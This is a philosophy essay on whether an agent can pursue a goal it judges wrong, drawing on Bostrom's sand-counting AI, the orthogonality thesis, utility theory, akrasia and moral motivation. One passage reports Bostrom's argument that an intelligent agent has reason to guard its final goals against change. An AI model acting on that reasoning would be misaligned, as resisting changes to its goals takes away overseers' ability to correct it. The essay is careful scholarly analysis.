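# Can an agent pursue a goal it believes to be wrong? Duties, subgoals and utility functions

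## The question and the concepts it needs

In philosophy and decision theory, an agent is anything that can deliberate and then act. Most agents in the literature are people, but some are committees, companies or machines. One can describe an agent by its goals, meaning what it tries to bring about, such as more money or fewer accidents, or by its beliefs about what it ought to do. For most people, the two usually overlap heavily, because people tend to pursue things they think worth having. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's goals and these beliefs can conflict outright, and about which come first when they agree.

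An example helps to keep them apart. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom gives the machine no opinion about whether it should count sand, but we can imagine two versions that have one. The *dutiful counter* counts as many grains as it can because it believes that this is its duty. The *reluctant counter* also counts as many as it can, but believes that doing so is wrong. Either counter could be a person instead of a machine.

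Someone watching the beach might never tell the dutiful counter from the reluctant one. Both start at dawn, use the fastest method they can find, and chase off tourists who kick over the piles. A difference might show if their beliefs changed. The dutiful counter may well stop if it is persuaded that it has no duty to count, but the reluctant counter will presumably carry on, with an easier conscience, if it is persuaded that counting is harmless.

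It is unclear whether the reluctant counter is possible. Perhaps an agent that spends all its waking hours counting cannot really believe that counting is wrong, despite what it says. Or perhaps it does believe this, but a compulsion makes it count, so that the counting is hardly its own action. The dutiful counter seems possible but is hard to describe. On one description, its utility function, roughly the quantity whose expected amount it maximises, is the number of grains counted. On another, its ultimate goal is to do its duty, and counting sand is only a subgoal.

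### Final goals and subgoals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A subgoal, which many authors call an instrumental goal, is something the agent pursues because it serves another of its goals. Armstrong (2012), in *General purpose intelligence*, gives the example of a man with a gun held to his head. He can be made to file papers, push buttons or walk dogs, and he will attend to the smallest details of the task. His final goal is to avoid being shot, and the threat has changed his subgoals without changing his intelligence.

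We therefore cannot infer an agent's final goals from how hard or how well it works. Yudkowsky makes much the same point in *Orthogonality Thesis* with an alien who offers humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no intellectual difficulty asking how many paperclips a plan would yield and searching for a plan that yields many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would ask the same questions.

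New information affects the two kinds of goal differently. If the alien stops paying, the humans stop bending wire. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more, but has a reason to guard its final goals against change, because a future self with different final goals would do less to achieve the present ones. One of the exceptions matters for the dutiful counter. An agent can have a final goal about itself, such as Bostrom's example of wanting to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion. "Do my duty" could be another, since it concerns the agent's own conduct rather than sand.

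### Duty

An agent can value the keeping of duties without being bound by duty in the sense philosophers usually mean. A deontological commitment is a commitment to do or refrain from a kind of act because duty requires it, even when breaking the commitment would bring about more good. Consequentialism, by contrast, judges acts by the states of affairs they produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the difference with a familiar case. Five people in a surgeon's care will die without new organs, and a sixth, who is healthy, could supply all of them. If nothing else is at stake, a straightforward consequentialist has to approve of killing the sixth, while a deontologist forbids it.

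Familiar versions of deontology also forbid a killing that would prevent several other people from committing killings of the same sort. They require each agent to obey the norm, not to maximise total obedience to it. Deontologists differ over how strict such norms are. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast traditional Roman Catholic moral theology, which never permits intentionally killing an innocent person, with deontologists who allow breaking such a rule when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe.

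The dutiful counter's duty is odd because it requires maximising, but it can still be deontological in structure. Suppose the counter could leave the beach and recruit ten better counters, so that more of Boracay's sand got counted in the end. An agent that cared only about the total would leave. If the dutiful counter believes its duty is to count as many grains as *it* can, it stays, and the lower total gives it no reason to leave. Both agents maximise something, but the dutiful counter maximises only its own count.

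### Belief and desire

Many philosophers explain action by pairing a belief with a desire. A person walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes it is there. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, distinguished sharply between the two. As Bostrom reports his view, a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire, even if it is a belief about what it would be good to do.

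Hume's division gives quick results for the two counters, which is a good reason to be wary of relying on it too early. On his view, the dutiful counter's belief that it has a duty can move it to count only alongside a desire, most naturally a desire to do its duty. Without a matching desire, the reluctant counter's belief that counting is wrong could have no effect, leaving it moved only by its desire to count. Opponents of Hume reply that moral beliefs, unlike other beliefs, can move an agent without a separate desire. If they are right, the dutiful counter needs only its belief, and the reluctant counter feels at least some pull to stop.

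### Expected utility

Decision theorists have a more exact way to talk about what an agent is after. They assign a number, a utility, to each possible outcome. The expected utility of an uncertain option is then the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$EU(L)=\sum_k p_k\,u(O_k)$$

Here $L$ is the option, $O_k$ are its possible outcomes, $p_k$ their probabilities and $u$ the utility function. An agent's utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number.

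It may not be obvious where such numbers could come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) answers with an example about holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer her a lottery ticket that sends her to Cardiff with some probability and otherwise to Amsterdam, and adjust the probability until she no longer cares whether she gets the ticket or a certain trip to Bangkok. Say that this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. The ticket is then worth

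$$\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac34\cdot 1=\tfrac34,$$

and since she rates Bangkok equal to the ticket, Bangkok gets 3/4 too. If someone now offers her a ticket with an 80 per cent chance of Cardiff, its expected utility is 0.8 and she should prefer it to Bangkok. At 70 per cent she should prefer Bangkok. The end points are arbitrary, much as they are on a thermometer. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and every comparison between options stays as it was.

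The numbers in this procedure come from the traveller's preferences. She did not need to consult the numbers or to have heard of utility. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern generalized the procedure in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They proved that if an agent's preferences among lotteries meet a short list of conditions, or axioms, some utility function represents those preferences, and that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

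If the number of grains is the counter's utility function, the counter must always prefer more grains to fewer. By the same arithmetic as the holiday case, it must also be indifferent between 750 grains for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of 1,000 grains and a 1/4 chance of none. A cautious counter that takes the certain 750 has a different utility function, one that still rises with the number of grains but more and more slowly. The counter's ranking must also depend only on grains. If it would ever give up a few grains to keep a promise, the number of grains alone cannot represent its preferences.

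The word "prefer" is also ambiguous. Some economists use it for choices, or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists use it for a judgement that one option is more desirable or more choice-worthy, which explains the choice. The distinction matters little for the traveller but a great deal for the reluctant counter. The counter chooses to count every morning, so in the economists' sense it prefers counting, and its opinion that counting is wrong does not affect the ranking. In the other sense, it is unclear that the agent prefers counting at all. These different uses of "prefer" may explain much, though probably not all, of the apparent disagreement about whether such an agent "has" a utility function over grains.

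### Three senses of "wrong"

The reluctant counter believes that counting is wrong, and "wrong" could mean at least three things.

"Wrong" could mean *morally wrong*. Suppose the counting crushes turtle eggs, and the counter thinks nobody may destroy them for a tally.

"Wrong" could mean *not worth pursuing*. The counter may think the tally is harmless but will never matter to anybody. Yudkowsky rejects the prediction that a machine built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal and discard it as stupid, which is "wrong" in this sense.

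"Wrong" could also mean *contrary to what the agent has most reason to do*. In this case, the counter has weighed everything, including the eggs, the pointlessness, and any enjoyment it gets from counting, and has concluded that it should stop.

Someone can make one of these judgements without making the others. Many people think their own hobby is pointless, but few of them think it is immoral. A counter might think its work is innocent and valuable but still judge that it has most reason to leave the beach because the tide is coming in. It is more controversial whether someone can think an act is immoral and also think she has most reason to do it. She can if moral considerations are one kind among several that she weighs. Anyone who holds that moral considerations always outweigh the rest will say that she has misunderstood one of the two judgements.

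Three characters from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) show why it matters which sense is meant. Julie picks a holiday she knows is more expensive. Jimmy orders chocolate mousse while judging that dry cereal would be healthier. Neither choice is puzzling, because each thinks the chosen option is worse in one respect but better overall. Joseph, by contrast, does one thing while convinced that another is better all things considered. Many people suspect that he does not really think the other option is better, or that he is not really free.

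A reluctant counter that thinks its counting is *morally* wrong may be no stranger than Jimmy. It believes that counting is bad in one respect but that other considerations make up for this. A counter that thinks it has most reason to stop, but keeps counting, is in Joseph's position. Someone who points to cheerful, unrepentant wrongdoers to show that a reluctant counter is possible has therefore defended only the first, easier case.

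### Where the question arose

Philosophers have long discussed predicaments like Joseph's under the name of weakness of will, or akrasia, which means intentionally acting against one's own judgement of what is best. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that this ever happens. He says that nobody who knows or even believes that a better course is open to him will continue on the one he is following. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare defended a similar denial in the twentieth century. Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper shaped most later discussion, conceded that no one can prove that such actions exist but was certain that they do.

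The usual examples in this debate are lapses, such as having one drink too many or spending an evening on the couch instead of grading papers. The reluctant counter, by contrast, is patient and well organised, and it plans years ahead for a project it condemns. An explanation that works for lapses may not work for this agent.

A separate discussion began in 2012 among people thinking about advanced artificial intelligence. Bostrom's sand-counting machine illustrated what he called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any degree of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which he distinguished from rationality in any richer sense. Häggström (2021) credits Bostrom with the first formal statement of the thesis and finds it implicit in a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. Everyone involved allowed for exceptions.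 Armstrong, who defended a narrower version in an essay also in 2012, noted that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent whose goal is to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. He also suggested in passing that many systems of duty translate into utility functions.

Some people object to the thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and act on it. The essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* relies on the premise that moral beliefs constrain final goals, so an agent that came to believe its goal was morally wrong would have a very good reason to drop it. This premise is directly relevant to the reluctant counter.

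The orthogonality thesis bears only indirectly on this question. In Yudkowsky's account, a machine that maximises paperclips works out which actions lead to more paperclips and never considers whether making them is justified. Bostrom's counting machine could also be highly intelligent and have no view on whether it should be counting. The reluctant counter, by contrast, has considered whether it should be counting and concluded that its goal is wrong. Someone could therefore accept that the indifferent machine is possible and still deny that the reluctant one is.

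## Whether an agent can pursue what it judges to be wrong

The oldest argument against the reluctant counter rests on a claim about action and has little to do with morality. The claim, which philosophers call the guise of the good, is that whenever people do something on purpose, they see something good in it. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, finds versions of it in Plato and Aristotle, and in Kant, who called it an "old formula of the schools". The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held it too. If they are right, no agent could count sand on purpose while seeing nothing good in it.

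### Seeing some good in it

Elizabeth Anscombe, who helped revive the doctrine in the twentieth century, thought we can keep asking "Why?" until the agent mentions something that shows what is desirable about the aim. Suppose a man says he is pumping water so that it will run a mile further south. We still want to know what he wants that for. If he adds that the water will then reach children who have no other clean supply, we have nothing left to ask. One of Anscombe's own examples is a man who finds every green book in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof, and says he has no particular reason. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, with no interest in anything a radio provides. Quinn argued that nothing could rationalise this behaviour, and arguably it isn't intentional action at all.

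The reluctant counter could turn out to be like the radio man. If it can't name anything that attracts it to the tally, its counting starts to look involuntary, however complex it is.

Tenenbaum supports the doctrine with an analogy between action and belief. To believe that it is raining is to take it as true that it is raining, which is why there is something wrong with saying "It's raining outside, but I don't believe it". On his view, acting intentionally is related to the good in roughly the way that believing is related to the true. There would then be something similarly wrong with an agent saying "I'm counting, and nothing whatever speaks for it".

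This is a serious argument, but its force depends on how much good the agent has to see in the action. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, one of the doctrine's main recent defenders, required only a belief that there is *some* good in it. The reluctant counter can easily meet this requirement. It may like the neatness of the piles, or find the work soothing, and still think these attractions trivial beside the crushed turtle eggs. Raz accepted that people sometimes act for what they consider the lesser reason. He also allowed exceptions even to his modest version of the doctrine, typically where an agent doesn't fully control what it does. Gregory discusses a variant on which we desire to do something only if we believe we have reason to do it. The result is much the same, since other reasons can outweigh a genuine one.

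On Raz's version, the counter only has to see some good in counting, and it can still think that counting is wrong overall. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Appearances of the Good*, a review of a book by Tenenbaum, calls this kind of middle position the orthodox one, if any position is. Tenenbaum's own view is stronger. He holds that to desire something is for it to appear good, and that to act is to go along with the appearance. But he also thinks that something can still appear good to an agent who knows better, as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. A squash player who longs to smash his racket into his opponent's face needn't believe there is any value in doing it.

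Christine Korsgaard, a leading interpreter of Kant, defended a much more demanding version. According to *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good*, she holds that agents always take themselves to be fully justified in what they choose. Since she also thinks that morality and rationality always coincide, an agent would always take itself to be acting in line with its duty. This version does rule out the reluctant counter, even one that thinks counting is merely immoral. The paper objects that moral evil would be impossible if agents could act against duty only by mistake and if, as the Kantian Barbara Herman held, acting from duty never led to a wrong act. It rejects both claims and concludes that people can intentionally do what they take to be contrary to duty.

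An agent may try to act contrary to duty and fail because its moral opinion is false. If there were never any turtle eggs on the beach, and nothing is wrong with counting sand, then the reluctant counter is doing something permitted while believing it wrong. It is still reluctant, because the possibility of a reluctant agent depends on its judging the act wrong, whether or not that judgement is true.

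### Judgements that move the agent

Another way to rule out the reluctant counter starts from its moral judgement. Judgement internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right or wrong necessarily involves some motivation. In Bromwich's (2013) version, if I sincerely judge that I morally ought to do something, I will be motivated to do it. Externalists deny this. Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics* that, on their view, moral judgements motivate only people who happen to have a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right.

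"Some motivation" is compatible with almost anything the reluctant counter does. It may feel a pang every morning and still count because its wish for the total is stronger. To rule the counter out, an internalist has to claim that the judgement brings enough motivation to outweigh such a wish.

R. M. Hare argued that anyone who judges that they ought to do something will do it if they can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument. Hare started from the idea that judgements about what one ought to do are for guiding conduct, so they have to answer the question "What shall I do?" No description of the world answers that question. Only something like a command does, in this case a command to oneself: "Let me stop counting." So anyone who accepts "I ought to stop counting" must also accept the command. Hare held that accepting a command addressed to oneself *is*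 carrying it out, provided that the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able to. So an agent that is able to stop counting, and doesn't, never judged that it ought to.

Hare explained apparent exceptions in two ways. Some agents, he said, are psychologically unable to do what they think they should. His example was Medea, who cannot control her fury in Euripides' play. Other agents say "I know I ought to stop" but mean only that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say they ought to stop. They put the "ought" in inverted commas, so to speak, and are not themselves judging that they should stop.

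Neither explanation suits the reluctant counter very well. It may be compulsive, since some compulsions are patient and well organised, but nothing in the description of the case requires a compulsion. J. L. Austin made a similar point about ordinary temptation. He described taking two segments of an ice cream bombe at High Table when there was one for each person, without snatching them or wolfing them down, and said that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". The inverted-commas explanation fits poorly if nobody else on Boracay objects to the counting. The counter then has no one to quote, so if it still says that counting is wrong, the natural conclusion is that it is giving its own view.

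Hare's argument seems weakest at the step he called a tautology. A person lying in bed can tell herself to get up, mean it, and stay where she is. Hare would say she didn't mean it, but only his theory seems to support that claim.

Still, he had a good reason for keeping his view. If judgements about what is best had no special link to action, he argued, failing to do what one thinks best would be no odder than noticing the roundest stone nearby and picking up a different one. Michael Bratman raised a similar worry, that deliberating about what is best would matter to action only in the way that deliberating about what is chic does, that is, only for people who happen to care. Most of us find it puzzling when someone does what they think is worse, so a theory that allows for the reluctant counter should leave the counter's behaviour at least somewhat puzzling.

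### Davidson's three principles

Donald Davidson tried to keep both the puzzle and the possibility. *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, his paper of 1970, sets out three principles, each of which he found close to self-evident:

- *Wanting leads to doing.* If an agent wants to do x more than it wants to do y, and believes itself free to do either, then it will do x if it intentionally does either.
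- *Judging leads to wanting.* If an agent judges that it would be better to do x than y, then it wants to do x more than y.
- *There are weak-willed actions.* Agents sometimes intentionally do one thing while judging that, all things considered, another would be better.

In the beach example, if the counter judges that it would be better to leave, then it wants to leave more than it wants to count. If it wants to leave more and thinks it can, it will leave. So weak-willed counting is impossible, and the third principle looks false.

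Davidson was careful not to treat weakness of will as a moral problem. In one of his examples, he has just relaxed in bed after a hard day when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, decay is slow at his age, and getting up may ruin his night's sleep, so he concludes that he would do better to stay in bed. Then he wearily gets up and brushes his teeth. His sense of what he ought to do tempts him to act against his better judgement, which favours comfort. Weakness of will therefore need not involve a base desire overcoming duty. By the same reasoning, even the *dutiful* counter could be weak-willed, if it got up despite thinking that this once it would be better on the whole to sleep in.

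His solution depends on a difference between two kinds of judgement. Consider the weather. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky at night makes rain unlikely. If both are present, we had better not conclude both that it will almost certainly rain and that it almost certainly won't. What each piece of evidence gives us is a judgement of support: *given the barometer*, rain is likely. Davidson thought that reasons for action work in the same way. In his notation, a judgement of this kind has the form

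$$pf(a \text{ is better than } b,\; r),$$

where *pf* stands for *prima facie*, and the whole can be read as "consideration $r$ supports $a$ over $b$". Different considerations can support opposite options without contradiction. Now let $e$ be everything the agent considers relevant. Then

$$pf(a \text{ is better than } b,\; e)$$

is the judgement that $a$ is better "all things considered". It is still conditional, because it only reports which way the considerations point. The judgement that goes with action is the plain one, "$a$ is better than $b$", which Davidson called unconditional and later writers often call all-out.

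The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the gap with Hercule Poirot, who can observe that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. In Davidson's account, the weak-willed agent stops at the same stage. It recognises that everything it believes and values supports leaving the beach, but doesn't judge outright that leaving is better. Davidson added that this needn't be a logical error. A person's beliefs and values can support one course of action and still cause him to reject it. He thought that such a person is irrational and can't fully understand what he is doing.

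Davidson's solution keeps his first two principles, so if the reluctant counter counts, it can't have made an all-out judgement that stopping is better. It has instead made an all-out judgement that counting is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this implication is clearest in Davidson's later work, where he identified intentions with all-out judgements. The counter sees that its reasons favour stopping, so it acts against its assessment of the reasons but not against its all-out judgement.

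Many philosophers find that unsatisfying. Bratman described Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine on a night when he needs to sleep. A friend points out that his reasons for abstaining are clearly stronger, and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it best to abstain, but he's drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that he is stuck at the Poirot stage. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) argues that Davidson has only rephrased the problem, and recommends giving up the principle that judging leads to wanting. Tenenbaum tries to rescue the guise of the good in a different way. On his account, the action appears good to the weak-willed agent, who has reason to distrust that appearance but takes the action as good anyway. Since taking an action as good isn't the same as *believing* it to be good, the agent can still believe that the other option is better.

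I think Sam's case is convincing, as far as any described case can be. If it is, Davidson's second principle is false as he worded it. He admitted that the wording might need changing, so this may not have troubled him much.

Another difficulty applies more to the counter than to Sam. Davidson notes that Aristotle seems to deny that anyone can be *habitually* weak-willed, because habitual action follows a principle and the weak-willed person acts against his principle. Davidson's answer was to treat habitual weakness as the same lapse repeated many times. That might describe a drinker, but the counter makes long-range plans, so it seems to have adopted a policy of counting. Either a policy can go against an agent's judgement as a single act can, or the counter has in some sense settled in favour of counting and only its moral opinion disagrees. In the second case, it is still reluctant in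 that it believes counting is morally wrong, but it no longer acts against its overall judgement.

### Wanting what is bad

Some philosophers think these attempts to reconcile the reluctant agent with the guise of the good are unnecessary, because the doctrine is false. Michael Stocker's *Desiring the Bad*, published in 1979, is the usual starting point. Stocker objected to philosophers' assumption that the good, and only the good, attracts. In his view, a person's evaluations are connected to her motives by many other things, including "mood, energy, and interest". One of his examples is a politician who once cared a great deal about other people's suffering and worked to relieve it, but who stops caring over the years. He can still believe that relieving suffering is good, but he has grown tired, or narrower in his concerns, and that belief no longer moves him to act.

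That example shows an evaluation without a motive. The reluctant counter needs something further, a strong motive without a favourable evaluation. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, tries to show that desires of this kind are possible and to explain why. (Tenenbaum's survey has the same title and reaches the opposite conclusion.)

Velleman starts from the same comparison with belief that defenders of the doctrine use. He grants that to desire something is to treat it as something *to be brought about*, and that one could call this "regarding it as good". But believing something and fantasising about it both involve, in a sense, regarding it as true. Someone daydreaming about winning the lottery treats it as true that she has won. Belief differs from daydreaming because we adopt beliefs in response to evidence and drop them when the evidence changes, so belief aims at truth. Velleman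 sees no sign that we regulate desires in a similar way to get the good right. We seem instead to regulate them by attainability. A person can wish for something she thinks impossible, but she can't desire it in the sense that might lead her to pursue it. On his view, desire therefore aims at the attainable, and desiring something doesn't amount to judging it worth having, just as daydreaming about winning the lottery doesn't amount to judging that one has won.

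Velleman argues that if desire aimed at the good in the way that belief aims at the truth, nobody could desire something that appeared bad to them, just as nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", which appears false to anyone who considers it. But people in silly, self-destructive or despairing moods seem to have such desires. Velleman's literary example is Milton's Satan, who cries "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe had argued that we can make sense of Satan only by finding the good he sees in evil, such as his freedom from submission. Velleman thinks that this turns him into "a rather sappy Satan", who loves liberty and glory but is mistaken about how to get them.

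Velleman uses an example of despair to extend the argument from desires to reasons. A man who has suffered a terrible disappointment draws the curtains and smashes some crockery. He does it because it is worthless, and he would stop if he came to think it was good for him. He isn't trying to feel better, since that would be one more absurd attempt at improvement. Velleman thinks the man still acts for a reason, because the smashing makes sense in light of his despair.

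Tenenbaum replies that Satan is more selective than Velleman suggests. If badness as such attracted him, he would also enjoy foul-tasting food and badly played music, and there is no sign that he does. Presumably he is attracted to *moral* badness and sees some good in it. Tenenbaum also discusses a jealous lover who smashes a picture of his beloved, and suggests that the lover may see good in the smashing even if he sees none in the broken picture. A defender could say the same about the crockery. I find this reply plausible for Satan but rather strained for the man in despair, who has told us that he would avoid the smashing if it seemed good from any point of view.

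Kieran Setiya argues that an agent can act intentionally without seeing her action as good. He starts from a view he shares with Anscombe, that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing and why. The "why" is whatever explains the action, and bad reasons can explain actions. So an agent could know that she is counting sand to get a higher total, and also know that a higher total is no good reason for anything. She would still meet every condition for acting intentionally. Tenenbaum objects that this confuses an observer's point of view with the agent's. An observer can say that I formed a belief on hopeless evidence, but I can't normally form a belief on evidence I consider hopeless. Perhaps I can't decide to act on a reason I consider worthless, either.

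Setiya has also attacked the motivation for the doctrine. According to *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, he argues that seeing an action as good isn't enough to make it intelligible. If the man with the green books told us only that having them on the roof was good, we might understand him no better.

The reluctant counter is possible even if Velleman and Setiya are wrong. Unlike Satan, who pursues evil because it is evil, the counter pursues a large number *although* it thinks that doing so is wrong. It needs a reason that it considers outweighed, whereas Tenenbaum's reply to Setiya concerns reasons that an agent considers worthless. Only a counter that sees nothing good in its work requires Velleman and Setiya to be right.

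### The amoralist

Externalists usually support their view with an imagined person, the amoralist, who makes moral judgements but doesn't care about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes an apparently rational and strong-willed individual who seems to judge acts right or wrong while remaining "utterly indifferent". If such a person is possible, judgement internalism is false, even in its weak form, which requires only that a moral judgement bring some motivation. *Motivação moral* (2022) treats the possibility of the amoralist as what divides internalists from externalists, and sides with the externalists.

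If an amoralist is possible, so is a reluctant counter. An amoralist who judges that counting is wrong but has a passion for large numbers will count, because her judgement gives her no motivation to stop. The possibility of a reluctant counter doesn't imply that an amoralist is possible, though. A reluctant counter with a troubled conscience is not an amoralist, and an internalist can accept that one is possible as long as the motivation internalism requires can be outweighed.

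The standard internalist answer to the amoralist is Hare's point about inverted commas. She may use moral words very accurately, but she isn't making moral judgements. When she calls theft "wrong", she means that other people call it wrong. Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, compared her to someone blind from birth who has learned to apply colour words correctly with the help of a machine. We might still hesitate to say that this person has the concept of red, and Smith thought our hesitation shows that reliable use of a word doesn't settle whether someone has mastered the concept. He also argued that externalists can't properly explain why people's motives so reliably change when their moral opinions do, unless they credit good people with a fetish for morality as such.

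Neither side seems likely to persuade the other with this case alone. The externalist claims to clearly imagine someone who sincerely judges an act wrong and doesn't care, while the internalist replies that the externalist has imagined someone who judges it wrong only in the "inverted commas" sense. They are describing the same person, and each relies on the disputed theory to say what that person thinks. One might therefore look at real people instead.

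### Offenders, patients and opinion surveys

Psychopaths are the obvious candidates for agents who pursue what they judge to be wrong, because they often say they know their crimes were wrong and seem untroubled by them. R. J. R. Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, interviewed ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of British secure hospitals. He used short stories in which a schoolchild breaks either a moral rule, for instance by hitting another child, or a convention, for instance by talking in class. Blair asked whether each act was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher had allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that permission makes it all right to talk but not to hit.

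Unlike the other inmates, the psychopaths did not draw this distinction. Surprisingly, they erred on the strict side, tending to say that breaking a convention would be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to show how well they had learned the rules. They were also less likely than the other inmates to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

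Internalists can use this result. If psychopaths don't grasp the difference between morality and convention, then they aren't indifferent to a genuine moral judgement. But twenty people is a small sample, and if the psychopaths were trying to look reformed, as Blair proposes, we can't tell what they really thought about talking in class.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, designed a version of the test in which calling every act wrong didn't help. They gave 109 incarcerated offenders a list of acts, told them that half were moral violations, and asked them to say which. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some components of the score did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

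This result removes an argument for internalism without providing one for externalism. A person could sort the acts correctly by knowing what other people condemn, and Hare would say the psychopaths are doing just that. The experiment tests whether they can sort the acts correctly, but internalists and externalists disagree about what else a moral judgement requires.

In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies proposed brain injury as a better test. She discusses people who suffered damage as adults to the ventromedial frontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. They had ordinary moral lives before the injury, so it would be odd to claim that they never learned moral concepts. In tests they reason about moral problems much as other people do, yet many behave irresponsibly in daily life. They also lack the small changes in skin conductance that emotionally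 charged pictures produce in most people. Roskies took this as evidence that they make normal moral judgments but lack the motivation to act on those judgments.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) replied that patients in these tests mostly judge what a character in a story should do. Internalism is about judging what *I* ought to do now, and a patient who can discuss a dilemma in a clinic may not form that judgement when he faces one. Skin conductance is also an indirect measure of motivation, since someone can be motivated to return a library book without sweating. Roskies's case still seems to me stronger than the one from psychopaths, because her patients had a normal moral education. But even if she's right, they are poor models for the reluctant counter, who plans very well, because they are known for planning badly about money and jobs as much as about morality.

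Other researchers have surveyed ordinary people about the amoralist. Shaun Nichols (2002), in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism*, described a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. About 85 per cent of respondents said that this man really understands that it is wrong. Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues (2015), in *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions*, tried to repeat the study and got quite different results. They also found that people were more willing to say that an unmotivated agent *understands* that an act is wrong than that he *believes* it is. Their surveys suggested that most people have some internalist conception of moral belief.

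Experiments like these can show how people use the word "believes", which is relevant because both sides have claimed common usage in their favour. But they don't settle whether a state could guide moral talk and moral reasoning without motivating the agent at all. If one could, a counter in that state would be possible, whatever we called the state.

Professional philosophers are also divided. Among the 931 respondents from leading departments in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 35 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism about moral motivation, 30 per cent towards externalism, and 35 per cent gave another answer. In the 2020 survey, about 41 per cent favoured internalism and 39 per cent externalism. An argument about the reluctant counter that assumes either view therefore starts from a premise that many philosophers don't accept.

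### If beliefs can motivate

The same dispute bears on the orthogonality thesis. One objection to the thesis is that an intelligent enough agent would discover what is right and act on it. *Superintelligence 9*, a post for a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes the philosopher John Danaher on a general form of this objection, which he calls the motivating belief objection. If some true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who holds them, and more intelligent agents have more true beliefs, then high intelligence requires some goals and rules out others.

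Hume's division between belief and desire would be enough to answer the objection, but Bostrom preferred not to rely on it. He described three ways the thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate.

Bostrom suggests that an agent's standing desires could be strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. He also suggests that high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. An agent could be excellent at planning and prediction but lack whatever faculty is needed to comprehend moral facts. Danaher compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution selects creatures for survival and needn't give them true beliefs about everything. Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires. Danaher finds such a system hard to imagine, partly because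 it's unclear what would count as corresponding to them.

All three possibilities would preserve the orthogonality thesis, but only overriding desires would produce a reluctant counter, an agent that believes counting is wrong and counts anyway. If beliefs can motivate, this agent also has some motivation to stop. An agent that never acquires the belief is merely ignorant or indifferent, and a system without beliefs can't hold that belief.

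Danaher expects the most resistance to the counterargument's appeal to overriding desires. A staunch moral realist, he says, will reply that moral beliefs are the most likely to overwhelm other motives, so an agent that acquired true moral beliefs would act on them regardless of its supposed final goals. Another objection, from a reader of the post, is that a motive is strong or weak only relative to other motives, so saying that desires can always outweigh motivating beliefs amounts to saying that Hume was wrong in a way that makes no practical difference.

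The realist's reply needs more support than Danaher gives it. People who are certain that they ought to stop drinking, or visit their mother, often struggle to do it, and some fail. If moral beliefs were overwhelming by nature, it is hard to see why anyone would need willpower to act on them. The realist might answer that humans are half-convinced or tired, and that a clearer mind would not struggle in this way. That may be true, but the existence of moral facts doesn't establish it.

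Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts which our moral judgements can get right or wrong. By itself, it doesn't imply that anyone knows those facts or that knowing them would move anyone to act. There are facts about which foods are bad for us, and some people who know them well still eat badly. A realist who is also an externalist should have no trouble accepting the reluctant counter, which has discovered a moral truth about counting and doesn't act on it.

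The threat comes from combining realism with two further claims. Suppose it is a fact that counting sand is wrong, that any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know this, and that knowing it would motivate the agent to stop. Then a very intelligent counter would have some motivation to stop, and so would Bostrom's indifferent machine once it found out. Whether either would actually stop still depends on how strong the motivation is.

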